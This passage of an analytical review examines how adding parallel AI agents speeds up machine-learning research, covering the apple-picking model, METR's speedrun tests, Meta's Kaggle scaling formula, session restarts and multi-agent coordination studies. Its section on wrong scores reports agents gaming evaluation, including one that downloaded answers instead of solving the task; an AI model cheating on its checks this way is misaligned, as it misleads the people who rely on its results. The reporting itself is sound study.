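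A reader of Davidson and Houlden objected that half the inputs to one of the main estimates are guesses by five lab employees, and worried that the formal presentation would make those guesses look like evidence. Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and place little faith in its exact numbers.

### Apples out of reach

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, give numbers and ability separate roles. They picture the possible improvements to a piece of software as apples on a tree. People can reach all of them. An agent picks faster for the same money, but only up to a certain height:

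apples remaining = h × e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − h) × e^(−r_H·x_H)

Here h is the share of apples within the agent's reach, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which that spending finds unpicked apples. The first term covers the low apples, which people and agents can both pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can pick.

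Suppose agents can reach 40% of the apples and find them ten times as fast per dollar as people do, with r_A = 1 and r_H = 0.1 for every $1,000. Agents working alone leave 75% of the apples unfound after $1,000, 60.3% after $5,000 and 60% after $300,000. People working alone overtake them at about $5,100. The best plan is to spend the first $1,800 or so on agents and the rest on people.

In this model, extra agents only clear the low branches sooner, so fleets of 300 and 300,000 end up with the same apples. A stronger AI model raises h. Cunningham and Shetty's rule is that one agent can be as good as one person, but two agents are not as good as two people. On a loose reading of the evidence, they value what agents of March 2026 could add to a heavily optimized program at about a week of professional work in one place and around a month in another. The model leaves out delays from experiments.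 It also leaves out human discoveries that bring new apples within an agent's reach, which they expect to happen in practice.

One argument that agents mostly find easy improvements is based largely on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible. The best human ideas in the contest include Muon, a method for updating a model during training, which cut the time by 21%. Developers of large commercial models have since adopted it. The agents' contributions were much smaller. One replaced slow loops with faster library calls, for a gain of about 1.2%, and another merged two chip operations, for about 0.9%. In a separate project, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent try about 700 changes to his training program over two days. About 20 helped, making training 11% faster, but they were mostly adjustments to existing settings.

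METR repeated the test with newer models in July 2026. Each of six models worked alone on a contest entry from March that trained in about 86 seconds, spending up to $10,000 over five days. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found nothing that held up when METR re-ran their solutions. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The contest's maintainer thought roughly 70% of the changes by these two were good enough to accept, but described them as mostly "fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants. The maintainer's favorite change was GPT-5.5's rewrite of the program that loads the training data, a kind of improvement people often make.

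To compare agents with people, METR estimated that a 1% improvement costs about $2,500 of human labor. It then calculated each model's expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The horizon was $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. Above those budgets, people would do better. These estimates depend heavily on the assumed cost of human labor for a 1% improvement. If that cost is $1,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 falls to $120, and if it is $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400.

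The results only partly fit the apple-picking model. The older models stopped improving early, as it predicts, but the newer ones kept improving as budgets rose into the thousands of dollars, with each doubling adding roughly the same amount. The starting entry already contained some agent-made improvements, so some of the easiest gains had already been made. Each run used a single agent on one problem, so the results don't show how a fleet would have done. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* calls the results underwhelming but adds that the newest generation of models could change that.

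### Copies that think alike

If agents fail because they can't come up with good ideas, the obvious remedy is a wider variety of agents. Copies of one model don't provide much variety because they share its blind spots. One commenter on Greenblatt and Lifland's post suggested that 1,000 AI research groups might produce the same 20 insights 50 times over.

Similar errors also make a group worse at judging ideas. Suppose 300 agents each estimate how promising an experiment is and take the average. If the errors of any two agents have a correlation of ρ, the average is as accurate as that of

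N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

independent judges. With ρ = 0.1, 300 copies count as 9.7 independent judges and 300,000 copies as 10. Thirty people whose errors have a correlation of 0.02 count as 19, so a human team could judge better than either fleet if its members are individually as accurate as the agents. The numbers are invented, but they show that even a mild resemblance is enough to waste most of a fleet, and that the huge fleet wastes more.

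A company that hires thousands of people quickly has to accept weaker applicants, as NormalCorp does, while the 300th copy of an AI researcher is as able as the first. But Greenblatt and Lifland grant that AI researchers could each match any single person and still do worse as a group than people do, because the AIs think too much alike, and they assume this problem is solved before AutomatedCorp exists.

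Training copies to differ, as Trammell suggests, might help, but it remains a proposal. Pushing some copies away from the approach the model rates highest creates variety, but it may also make those copies' attempts worse on average. Such training is worthwhile when the fleet can test many attempts quickly and keep the best, and less so when each test takes a day.

A small actor can vary its agents by giving them different instructions and starting points, or by running several openly released models side by side, since different companies trained them on different data. It can also train its own variants of these models. But the companies draw on much of the same public text, so their models' errors probably overlap.

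### More copies, longer runs or a stronger model

Anyone with a limited budget must choose between running more copies, running each copy longer, and paying for a stronger model. In METR's runs, experiments made up 70–90% of most agents' costs, so a model that costs twice as much per token would add only 10–30% to the bill. Doubling the number of copies, each with its own experiments, would double the bill but, with λ = 0.4, make progress only 1.32 times as fast.

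The stronger model therefore seems worth buying first, at least for problems like METR's. At 30 independent runs, switching to a model whose average attempt is one standard deviation better helps more than going from 30 runs to 300 with the weaker model. An actor that cannot use a closed model, because of secrecy or because the developer refuses access, has to use open models, which lag behind. It can make up for some of that lag by running more copies, but not where the weaker model cannot produce the necessary ideas.

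Longer runs help only if the model can use the extra time. In METR's test, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 would have gained almost nothing from a larger budget, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 still found improvements after thousands of dollars. Even for these two, raising spending from $1,000 to $10,000 added only about as much as raising it from $100 to $1,000.

More copies make the most sense on problems that no agent has worked on before. A program that only people have optimized probably still has many easy improvements left, and a few hundred agents can find them quickly if each test takes minutes and the score is reliable. A research group whose software has never been optimized by agents might gain a good deal from its first week with a fleet, and much less from its second.

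## Experiments that vary the number of agents on machine-learning tasks

In 2026 several groups measured the effect of adding agents by giving the same machine-learning problems to one agent and then to a team of four or eight. All of these experiments used scored problems, and none used more than eight agents, so they cover only the low end of the range up to a fleet of 300.

### One, four and eight workers on Kaggle competitions

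*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Meta that enters competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate machine-learning model for a given dataset. The system keeps a shared pool of every solution so far. Whenever an agent is free, a program picks a solution from the pool at random, favoring better ones, and the agent tries to improve it. About 15% of the time, the agent gets two solutions to combine instead. Each agent, which the paper calls a worker, has its own H200 chip and doesn't have to wait for the others.

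The test covered 30 past competitions (five easy, 20 of medium difficulty and five hard), with three runs of each. The score is the percentile rank, roughly the share of human entrants that a solution would have beaten, and 100 means first place. The workers ran on Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro in every row except the last.

| Setup | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 worker | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
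| 4 workers | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 8 workers | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| 8 workers, every attempt from scratch | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| 8 workers, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.7 | 81.5 | 83.1 |

After 24 hours, four workers scored 14.4 points higher than one, and eight scored 0.6 points higher than four. Each figure has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the gain from four workers to eight is too small to distinguish from noise. Much of that error probably comes from differences between competitions, which affect every setup alike, so the comparison may be more precise than the standard errors suggest. Even so, the results show no sign that the last four workers added much after the first few hours.

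Results varied widely around these averages. In two competitions, eight workers took first place within three hours. In others they got stuck early. In a competition to detect toxic comments, they were at the 8th percentile after both three and 72 hours. Since the extra time did not help, more workers probably would not have either. The gains came from competitions between these extremes, such as one on predicting magnetic interactions between atoms, where the eight workers rose from the 31st percentile to the 78th.

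### The fitted formula, term by term

Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted a formula to their runs with one, two, four and eight workers:

P(N, t) = 100 × g / (g + 1)

g = α × log(γt + 1) × log(βN + 1)

P is the percentile rank after t hours with N workers. g measures progress and can grow without limit. The first line converts g to a rank between 0 and 100, so that g = 1 gives a rank of 50, g = 3 gives 75 and g = 9 gives 90. The term log(γt + 1) is zero at the start and then grows by roughly the same amount with every tenfold increase in time. The term log(βN + 1) depends on the number of workers in the same way. Since the two terms are multiplied, doubling either one doubles g. The constants are α = 0.973, which sets the overall scale, γ = 2.631, which sets how soon extra hours bring diminishing returns, and β = 4.854, which does the same for extra workers.

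The paper doesn't state the base of the logarithms, but base 10 reproduces the measurements and natural logarithms do not. For one worker after 24 hours, log(2.631 × 24 + 1) is 1.807 and log(4.854 + 1) is 0.767, so g is 0.973 × 1.807 × 0.767, or 1.35, and P is 57, compared with the measured 56.8. For eight workers, the formula gives 74, about two points too high.

The formula also shows how long a larger team would need to match what one worker achieves in 72 hours:

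| Workers | g after 24 hours | Percentile rank after 24 hours | Time to match one worker's 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.35 | 57 | 72 hours |
| 8 | 2.81 | 74 | 4.3 hours |
| 300 | 5.56 | 85 | 1 hour |
| 300,000 | 10.84 | 92 | 21 minutes |

The data stop at eight workers, so the last two rows are extrapolations. They also depend on a ceiling of 100 that the researchers built into the formula. The g column does not depend on the ceiling and still shows steep diminishing returns. Doubling g takes eight times as many workers the first time, about 37 times as many the second time, and about 1,000 times as many the third.

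Measured by time, 300 workers are 74 times as fast as one and 300,000 are 205 times as fast, so the larger fleet is less than three times as fast as the modest one. Both figures are probably too high because the formula doesn't account for serial steps. A single training run in these competitions may take up to nine hours, and no number of workers can finish a solution in 21 minutes if it takes five hours to train.

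The formula also gives the best way to split a fixed budget of C chip-hours between workers and time:

best number of workers = √(γC / β)

The best split of 100 chip-hours is seven workers for about 14 hours. A fleet of 300 is the best size for a project that lasts 23 days, and a fleet of 300,000 would be best for one that lasts 63 years. Teams larger than the best size do only slightly worse. Three hundred workers use 7,200 chip-hours in a day and reach a rank of 84.8, while the best split of the same chip-hours, 62 workers for nearly five days, reaches 85.7. Hambardzumyan and colleagues found this in a system where workers never wait for one another, and they caution that it may not hold for other ways of organizing agents.

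### The same budget for one agent or several

In the Kaggle test, eight workers did better than one given the same number of chip-hours, even though one agent can do in turn whatever eight do at once and so should do at least as well. The eight workers led by 3.1 points after 24 chip-hours (three hours for eight workers, a full day for one), by 5.2 points after 96 and by 7.5 after 144. The paper's explanation is that several workers change the same solution in different ways before anyone knows which change is good, while a single worker tends to pursue one approach until it gets stuck. If that is right, a single worker that deliberately pursued several approaches might close some of the gap.

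Sharing the pool was essential to this result. In the fourth row of the first table, eight workers wrote every solution from scratch without seeing one another's work, and submitted the best attempt at the end. After 24 hours they were well ahead of a single worker but had almost stopped improving. By 72 hours the single worker had nearly caught up, scoring 63.5 to their 65.2. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that seven of the eight chips were wasted, except for the time they saved.

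That setup put independent runs at a disadvantage, however, because the workers had no memory of even their own earlier attempts, while the single worker kept improving its own. The test did not include eight agents that each build on their own work without seeing the others'.

*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares four agents with a single agent. The agents used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an openly released model, on four tasks: a programming contest about drawing rectangles on a grid, a program for a simulated chip that should run in as few clock cycles as possible, a puzzle about sliding across a board, and a script that trains a small language model for five minutes on one H100. Each setup had the same total token budget, $40 for the chip program and $20 for the other tasks, so each of the four agents had a quarter of the single agent's budget. The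 figures are averages of three runs.

| Task | One agent | Four independent agents | Team of four with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contest, thousands of points (higher is better) | 795 | 964 | 1,103 |
| Chip program, clock cycles (lower is better) | 1,426 | 1,220 | 1,097 |
| Sliding puzzle, score (higher is better) | 64.0 | 70.2 | 80.8 |
| Language-model training, prediction error (lower is better) | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.961 |

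Four independent agents beat one by 10% to 21% on three of the tasks, but did no better on language-model training, the task closest to AI research. Each of the four had a quarter of the single agent's budget, so they may still have reached the same result in as little as a quarter of the time. They did so only if the single agent was still improving when its budget ran out, and the single agents in this study tended to stop improving early.

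### Why long sessions make agents timid

An agent's session is the history it sends to the model at every step. Tan and colleagues found that agents became more cautious as their sessions grew. In the programming contest, the first changes were around 100 lines long. By the time the single agent had spent four dollars, it was changing only a few lines at a time and thinking much less before each change.

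On the chip program, the single agents often stopped trying. Of 763 turns, 532 produced no new version, and these used 66% of the money. In nearly all of them, the agent read at most one file, changed nothing and declared that it had reached a plateau. One agent wrote at 1,710 cycles that it had reached the practical limit, but it later got to 1,644, and the team with restarts reached 1,077.

The remedy was to restart the agents without their history. In the last column of the table, four agents could read one another's solutions, and at three points in the run all four discarded their sessions and files and started again from the best solution so far. Of the 36 restarts, 32 led to a new best solution within the next round. The first restart helped most. In the programming contest, the first restart raised the score by 11.2%, the second by 4.8% and the third by 1.7%.

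In the main comparison, the team had both shared solutions and restarts, so their effects can't be separated. A smaller test on the programming contest does separate them. From a point where progress had stalled, Tan and colleagues either let the agents carry on for 30 more attempts each or restarted them first. Carrying on gained 1.4% to 1.9% in every setup. Restarting gained 4.5% for a single agent, 7.0% for four independent agents and 9.2% for the team, at little more than half the cost. The team gained the most but started from a lower score, and it finished at about 1.04 million points, compared with about 1.05 million for the four independent agents. With three runs per setup and a large spread between them, the test gives good evidence that restarting helps but hardly any that sharing does.

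Restarts also make it less clear how much the other experiments show about the effect of adding agents. Four agents with $5 each work in four short sessions, while one agent with $20 works in a single long one. Some of the gain from four agents may come from the fresh starts, which a single agent could also have, though it would take longer. The study did not test a single agent with the full budget and restarts, so it can't show how much of the gain came from them.

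Agents also stalled in *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026), which took five prize-winning papers from 2025, removed each paper's new method from its code, and asked agents running on GPT-5 to find a method that beat the older ones. Only one of 15 runs succeeded. The agents mostly stopped improving after about nine hours, and giving the best run on each task another 12 hours and $10 did not improve the results.

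These runs also show how much a few independent attempts can help when results are erratic. On a scale where 1 equals the original paper's result, the average run scored 0.39 and the best of three runs scored 0.76. But Garikaparthi and colleagues examined more than 20 runs on one task, teaching a model new categories without making it forget the old ones, and found that all of them combined the same two known techniques under different names. Three hundred copies of that model would probably have done much the same. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and newer models may vary more.

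The single agents in this benchmark also gained nothing from running experiments in parallel. One agent launched three training jobs, saw empty log files, concluded that the jobs had failed, and canceled all three after 52 minutes. A fleet of such agents would waste experiment compute faster than a single agent would.

### More agents or a better model

In the Kaggle test, replacing Gemini 3.0 with Gemini 3.1 raised the score of eight workers after 24 hours from 71.8 to 81.5. This 9.7-point gain is far larger than the 0.6 points from going from four workers to eight, but smaller than the 14.4 points from going from one to four. Eight workers with the newer model scored about as well after three hours as eight with the older model did after 24.

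Hambardzumyan and colleagues also refitted their formula to the newer model, Gemini 3.1, using only runs with one and two workers. They kept β, the constant for the number of workers, at its old value, and the refitted formula predicted the eight-worker runs with a typical error of 3.6 points. The value of an added worker may therefore depend mostly on how the team works together and little on which model it uses. Under the refitted formula, one Gemini 3.1 worker reaches a rank of about 69 after 24 hours, nearly as high as four Gemini 3.0 workers.

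Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), at the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group and two universities, found an even larger advantage for the better model. In *AREAL-RSI*, they had agents speed up kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics chips. OpenAI's standard coding agent made the kernels 1.74 times as fast on average with the model GPT-5.6 Luna and 6.28 times as fast with the stronger GPT-6 Astra. Replacing the standard agent with a coordinated team of agents raised these figures to 2.30 and 8.59. The team therefore improved the result by about a third, while the stronger model more than tripled it. The team also had far more computing power, because each member got as much time as the single agent.

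The same paper compares three ways of using four agents. Agents that shared findings and had different specialties produced kernels that ran in 1.9% to 27.5% less time than those from four independent agents. Sharing findings without the specialties helped in five of seven cases and hurt in two. Zhou and colleagues ran each setup only once, so some of these differences may be luck. They did not test any other team size.

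These results support paying for a stronger model before adding more copies, at least once the team has three or four agents. A group limited to open models can still go from one agent to four at low cost, and that step produced the largest gain from adding workers in the Kaggle test.

### Time to a fixed result, measured on robots

Most of these experiments compare scores after a fixed time or budget, but *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured the time to reach a fixed result. Each coding agent had its own two-armed robot. After people had helped set up automatic checks and resets, the agents wrote and tested programs to control the robots, and could copy good ideas from one another's code.

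Learning to push a T-shaped block reliably into position took the agents about five hours with one robot and about two with eight. Learning to insert pins into narrow holes took more than an hour and a half with one robot and about 40 minutes with eight. Using eight times as many agents and robots therefore sped up learning by a factor of about 2.5 on the first task and somewhat over 2 on the second.

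If the speedup follows a power law, λ is 0.44 for the first task and about 0.4 for the second. On the block-pushing task, a fleet of 300 would then be about 12 times as fast as one agent, and a fleet of 300,000 about 260 times as fast. But Amdahl's law fits the same numbers if 31% of the work is serial, and then no fleet could be more than 3.2 times as fast as one agent. Xiao and colleagues also tested four robots. For the block-pushing task with four robots, the power law predicts 2.7 hours and Amdahl's law predicts 2.4 hours, but ordinary variation between runs could easily hide that difference. Teams of up to eight agents are too small to show which law holds, and the two laws' predictions for a modest fleet of 300 differ by a factor of about four.

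The larger team also worked less efficiently. Agents spent more time summarizing one another's work and less time running experiments, so each robot stood idle more often. Token use per minute rose faster than the number of agents, which implies eight agents used at least three times as many tokens as one agent did to learn the pin task. Someone in a hurry might accept the extra token use, since tokens are cheap compared with robots.

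### What happens when the score is wrong

Extra agents help only if the score can identify the good attempts. Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested this by letting their eight Kaggle workers score their own solutions, as many earlier systems do. After 24 hours the workers had a rank of 56.8, the same as a single worker with an outside score, so unreliable scoring had canceled the gain from the seven extra workers. After 72 hours their rank had fallen to 56.3.

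One cause was bugs that produced false successes. In one case, an agent's scoring code compared text labels with numbers, and a standard software library reported an error of zero for any prediction. A search guided by such a score will never replace the faulty solution as its best. The outside score avoided this by testing every solution on the same data, whose correct answers the agents never saw.

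Agents can also cheat. When the researchers tried the same system on 20 research problems, it beat the best published result on 11, but a manual check of the code found that only six of the 11 were clean. In the worst case, an agent asked to answer questions about financial reports downloaded the answers from the internet and looked them up in a table. The clean successes were mostly on problems where the agents had to train a model from scratch, such as predicting the properties of molecules, and came from combining known techniques.

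A larger fleet makes this problem worse. A loophole that only one run in 100 finds will very likely turn up among 300 runs, and a fleet that keeps the highest score will then select a cheating run over the honest ones. The actor needs someone to check the winning run, and perhaps the next several.

The models may also remember good solutions instead of finding them. Winning Kaggle entries are public, so more attempts may just give a model more chances to recall one. METR (2026) raises the same concern about the NanoGPT speedrun, where the useful ideas may already be in the models' training data. METR also warns that agents may do well on textbook-sized training problems but be unable to improve the heavily optimized methods of leading laboratories. If so, the gains from extra agents in these experiments may overstate what the same agents would add to new research.

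### Fleets larger than eight

Trammell proposes a test in which groups of increasing size work on NanoGPT training for the same length of time. This would show directly how much a modest fleet adds. A search found no published results of such a test, or of any controlled comparison with dozens or hundreds of agents on a machine-learning problem. The four-agent experiment on language-model training by Tan and colleagues comes closest.

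Larger runs have been done, but without a smaller fleet for comparison. Several grew out of autoresearch, Karpathy's program for having a single agent improve a training script. According to Fortune (2026), he reported an 11% speedup from applying the agent's 20 successful changes to a larger model than the one it had worked on, so improvements found in small, quick tests can carry over to a model of that size. In a separate trial, Karpathy used eight agents, four Claude and four Codex, each with its own chip. Rhodes, in *Karpathy's multi-agent research org experiment*, concludes that the agents worked in parallel successfully but failed at scientific judgment.

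Another test gave autoresearch 16 chips instead of one. A commenter in Hacker News' *Scaling Karpathy's Autoresearch* calculated that the 16 chips took about 4.5 hours to reach a result that took one chip about 44 hours. That is roughly ten times as fast, for about 1.6 times as many chip-hours. A forum comment is weak evidence, and the test changed the amount of compute for experiments, not the number of agents. Still, a tenfold speedup from 16 chips is much better than what the robot teams achieved, and it suggests that short training runs are easy to run in parallel.

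Autoresearch@home links agents running on volunteers' computers. BestHub's *630‑Line Autoresearch Generates 81 Agents, 2,300 Experiments and Ten Pre‑training Insights* reports that it grew from 13 agents to more than 80 in four days and completed over 2,000 experiments. One agent wrote 5,895 hypotheses that nobody tested. Because the group grew while it worked and later agents could build on earlier results, we can't tell from its record what 80 agents achieve that 13 would not.

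Prime Intellect, a company that rents out computing power, ran the most experiments. Its *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks in which Codex and Claude Code worked on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of time. The agents made about 10,000 training runs using about 14,000 H200-hours, equivalent to some 42 chips running around the clock. Their best result needed 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the 2,990 of the best human entry. The company doesn't report what a tenth of the runs would have achieved.

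Running Trammell's test once would take less compute than Prime Intellect used. Fleets of one, 10, 100 and 300 agents, with one chip per agent for a day, would use about 9,900 chip-hours in total. Running each fleet three times, as Tan and colleagues did with their teams, would take about 30,000 chip-hours, roughly twice what Prime Intellect used.

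## Experiments on how agents divide work and share results

In most of the machine-learning experiments, every agent worked on a complete solution, and a score determined which solution to keep. Much research instead requires agents to split a problem into parts, tell one another what they find, and put the parts together. Researchers have tested this kind of teamwork mostly on web searches, office tasks and puzzles, and nearly always with fewer than ten agents. These tests don't measure the pace of research, but they show how adding agents can make a result worse.

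### How added agents do harm

An agent can pass on only a small part of what it knows. In the coding sessions that SemiAnalysis recorded, a typical request carried about 142,000 tokens of history. A 1,000-token report would leave out more than 99% of that history, perhaps including a failed test that the recipient might then repeat. The Kaggle teams avoided much of this loss by sharing whole programs, which another agent can run without knowing how they were developed.

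There can also be too many reports. A fleet of 300 agents has 44,850 pairs (n(n − 1)/2), which a central coordinator reduces to 300 links. But the coordinator then has to read 300,000 tokens every round, twice the history of that typical coding request. Seventeen lower coordinators with about 18 agents each would spread the reading, but each finding would be summarized twice before reaching the top.

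When the final result needs every part to be right, one agent's error can make the whole result wrong. According to a theorem in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026), if n agents work on separate parts, make mistakes independently, and nothing checks their work, the combined result can fail up to n times as often as a single agent does. With 300 agents that each have a 1% chance of error, the result is wrong 95% of the time. A check that catches nine errors in ten lowers this to 26%.

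Agents that don't know one another's plans may do the same work twice, unless someone assigns them different directions at the start. Agents that read one another's answers may come to think alike. If this raises the correlation between their errors from 0.1 to 0.5, then by the earlier formula, 300 agents are equivalent to about two independent judges instead of 10.

### Five ways to organize agents

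Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran the broadest comparison of ways to organize agents. The researchers, from Google and MIT, tested five:

- A single agent does everything in one sequence of steps.
- Independent agents work in parallel without communicating, and the system joins their outputs at the end.
- In a centralized team, a coordinating agent hands out subtasks, then checks and combines the results.
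- In a decentralized team, the agents debate in rounds until they agree.
- A hybrid team has a coordinator and also lets the agents exchange messages directly.

They tried these with nine models, the strongest being GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on six sets of tasks. One model was unavailable for two of the sets, which left 260 combinations. Each team had the same total budget as the single agent, so its members had to share it. The next table gives the single agent's average success rate and the relative change with two kinds of team.

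| Tasks | Single agent | Independent agents | Centralized team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| Planning how to craft items in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50% |
| Office work with 16 software tools | 62.9% | −11% | −1% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | 0% |
| Fixing bugs in software | 52.2% | −15% | −3% |
| Command-line work, some of it machine learning | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |

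The centralized team raised the success rate on financial analysis from 34.9% to 63.1%, a gain of 81%. Decentralized teams did best on web research (+9%) and office work (+6%). Across all tasks and all four kinds of team, the average change was −0.3%.

The financial questions were easy to divide among agents. For a merger, one agent could read the news, another the company's official filings, and a third could assess the effect on its operations. A single agent worked through such sources in turn and covered them thinly. The Minecraft tasks are short chains of steps. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone to the crafting grid and made the wall. A centralized team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents, although only the crafting was needed, and used up much of its budget on messages about the task.

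The study fixed the total budget at an average of about 4,800 tokens of reasoning per trial, so three agents had about 1,600 each. Kim and colleagues found that the total number of turns grows roughly as the number of agents to the power 1.7, and concluded that with more than three or four agents, each has too few tokens left for reasoning. But an actor with a modest fleet doesn't split one agent's budget among 300 agents. The research agents in the earlier experiments each spent from a few dollars to thousands of dollars. The study therefore tests whether to divide a fixed budget among several agents, but not whether a larger budget and more agents would help.

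Kim and colleagues also varied team size from one to nine agents, using two Google models. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents. The stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little beyond five agents under central coordination, and its decentralized teams peaked at a smaller size than Flash's.

### The 45% threshold and its regression

The study's best-known result is a rule of thumb that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of the tasks. It comes from a regression, a formula fitted to all 260 results, which predicts the success rate from 19 quantities such as the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents. Two of its terms produce the threshold:

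effect of adding agents = (0.040 − 0.236 × b) × a

Here a is the logarithm of one plus the number of agents, and b is the single agent's success rate. The regression measures both in standard deviations from their averages. The effect of adding agents is positive when b is below 0.040/0.236, or 0.17, and negative above it. Kim and colleagues convert that threshold to a single-agent success rate of about 45%.

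This threshold is much less exact than it looks. The 0.040 has a confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155, so the crossing point could lie anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above it, even if the 0.236 is exactly right. The 0.236 is also uncertain, and it was no longer statistically significant when Kim and colleagues allowed for their results coming from only six sets of tasks. The term for the single agent's success rate on its own remained significant, but its positive coefficient means only that teams do better on tasks that single agents also do well.

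The table also has exceptions to the rule. Decentralized teams gained on office work even though the single agent scored far above 45%, and centralized teams lost heavily on command-line work even though the single agent scored far below that. But on the two sets of tasks that the researchers added later, bug fixing and command-line work, the threshold correctly predicted in 94% of 16 cases whether a team would help.

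The regression explains about 37% of the variation in success rates among results left out of the fitting. A formula with only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36%, so all the measures of how the teams coordinated add about one percentage point. Kim and Liu (2026) report in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, a summary for general readers, that an earlier version with four sets of tasks explained 51%. The regression does better at choosing among the five ways to organize agents. It picked the best one for 87% of the combinations left out, compared with 20% for random guessing. But Kim and colleagues concede that it has trouble predicting success rates on kinds of tasks it was not fitted to, which include AI research.

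As models improve, they will pass 45% on more tasks, and if something like the threshold is real, teams will stop helping on those tasks. Teams would remain useful on the tasks that newer models find hard, which include most research problems.

### What "17.2 times" means

Kim and Liu report that independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2 and centralized teams by only 4.4, because the coordinator catches mistakes before they reach the final answer. The 17.2 figure cannot mean that independent agents fail 17 times as often as a single agent. Single agents failed on 53% of the tasks, so even a team that always failed would fail only 1.9 times as often.

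The full study measures error amplification in two ways. The first, the ratio of failure rates, is about 1.1 to 1.3 for the teams. The second, which gives the figures of 17.2 and 4.4, uses the tokens in the agents' records to estimate how much extra computation coordination failures cause. This second measure is hard to interpret for independent agents, because they never communicate and the study lists their coordination failure rate as zero. In the regression, error amplification had no significant effect on success, either by itself or together with the number of tools.

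Centralized teams left out needed information in 8% of cases, against 24% for independent agents, and contradicted themselves in 9%, against 17%. But the study's system joined the independent agents' outputs together without choosing among them. A system that runs agents independently on a scored problem keeps the best answer and discards the rest, so an error in one run does not harm the others. That difference probably explains why four independent agents beat a single agent on three of four tasks in the experiments by Tan and colleagues but did worse than one on most tasks in this study.

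### Sixteen agents and a hidden flag

Only one of these tests reached the size of a modest fleet, and it used a guessing game. Shaw, in *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?*, describes an experiment by a joint laboratory of Harvard and NTT Research. Each agent saw one small piece of a hidden flag, and the group had to identify the country by exchanging opinions. As the group grew from 4 to 128 agents, accuracy rose up to 16 agents, leveled off at 32 and fell at 64 and 128. Shaw gives no accuracy figures, and the underlying paper was still under peer review.

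Larger groups failed because they split into camps. In one run, 16 agents agreed on the right country, while 64 agents divided between two answers. The laboratory counts a group as polarized if no answer has strong support and at least two answers each have a quarter of the agents. An added agent can strengthen the wrong camp as well as the right one. A piece of flag with a red band next to a white one fits Austria, Indonesia and Poland, and a large group may hold enough such pieces to sustain support for a wrong answer.

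The peak at 16 agents depends on details of the game. Once the pieces cover most of the flag, another agent's piece adds little new information, so the useful group size presumably depends on how large the pieces are. Shaw adds that the number is specific to the models and how they communicate. The game also requires the whole group to agree without any way to test an answer, whereas a research group that disagrees about two training methods can run both and see which works better, however many agents backed the worse one.

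Some changes other than size helped. In the best arrangement, GPT-4o agents looked at the pieces and GPT-5.4, a stronger model, made the decision. The same arrangement did much worse when GPT-4o decided. Kim and colleagues found the reverse in web research, where stronger subordinate agents helped more than a stronger coordinator. The two findings are consistent if the stronger model should do the hardest thinking, which is weighing the evidence in the flag game and finding it in web research.

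The evidence conflicts on whether mixing models reduces sameness. In the flag game, groups of eight that combined GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 beat groups of either model alone. On web research, centralized teams with mixed models scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams using only the stronger model, while decentralized mixed teams scored 2 points higher. An actor that runs several open models together should therefore not count on a large gain from variety.

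### Agents that look for research questions

One small test comes closer to open-ended research. In *AI-Supervisor*, Long (2026) built a system whose agents search for gaps in a field, or problems that existing methods leave unsolved. The agents first work separately, then read one another's findings and propose what to examine next. A coordinator merges or drops proposals, and the system treats a gap as verified if at least two agents report it. Long ran the system with one, three, five and seven agents on 10 tasks. Each task came from a published paper, and the score out of 5 measures how closely the agents' gaps match the one that the paper filled.

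| Agents | Average match | Best match | Gaps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.97 | 4.10 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 3.39 | 4.10 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 3.23 | 4.00 | 4.3 |
| 7 | 3.19 | 4.00 | 3.9 |

Extra agents weeded out weak ideas but never improved the best one. Long recommends three agents, but differences of 0.1 or 0.2 on 10 tasks could easily be noise. In a separate comparison on 15 tasks, the share of good gaps was 24.0% in the best single agent's list, 22.7% when all the agents' lists were merged, and 29.7% with the full procedure. The best match was again the same in every case.

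Requiring two agents to agree suits a search for gaps already known to be real. It may work badly for original research, because the most valuable question may be one that only one agent in 300 thinks of. All the agents ran on Qwen-72B-Instruct, a fairly weak model by current standards, and the paper's seven experiments cost about $80 in total.

### Searching in parallel

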